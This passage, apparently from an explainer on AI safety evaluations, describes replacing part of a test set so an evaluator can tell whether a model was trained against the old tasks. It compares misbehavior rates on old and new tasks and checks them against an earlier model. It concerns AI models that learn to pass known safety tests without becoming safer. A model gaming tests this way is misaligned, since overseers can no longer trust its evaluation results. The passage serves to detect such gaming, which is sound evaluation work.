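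Replacing only part of the set also lets the evaluator detect training against the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of runs on the 40 old tasks and 11 percent on 20 new ones. The new tasks might be more likely to provoke misbehavior, so the evaluator should also run both groups on a model that the developer finished before the old tasks came into use. If that earlier model misbehaves about equally often on both, the newer model has probably learned to pass the old tasks without becoming much safer.
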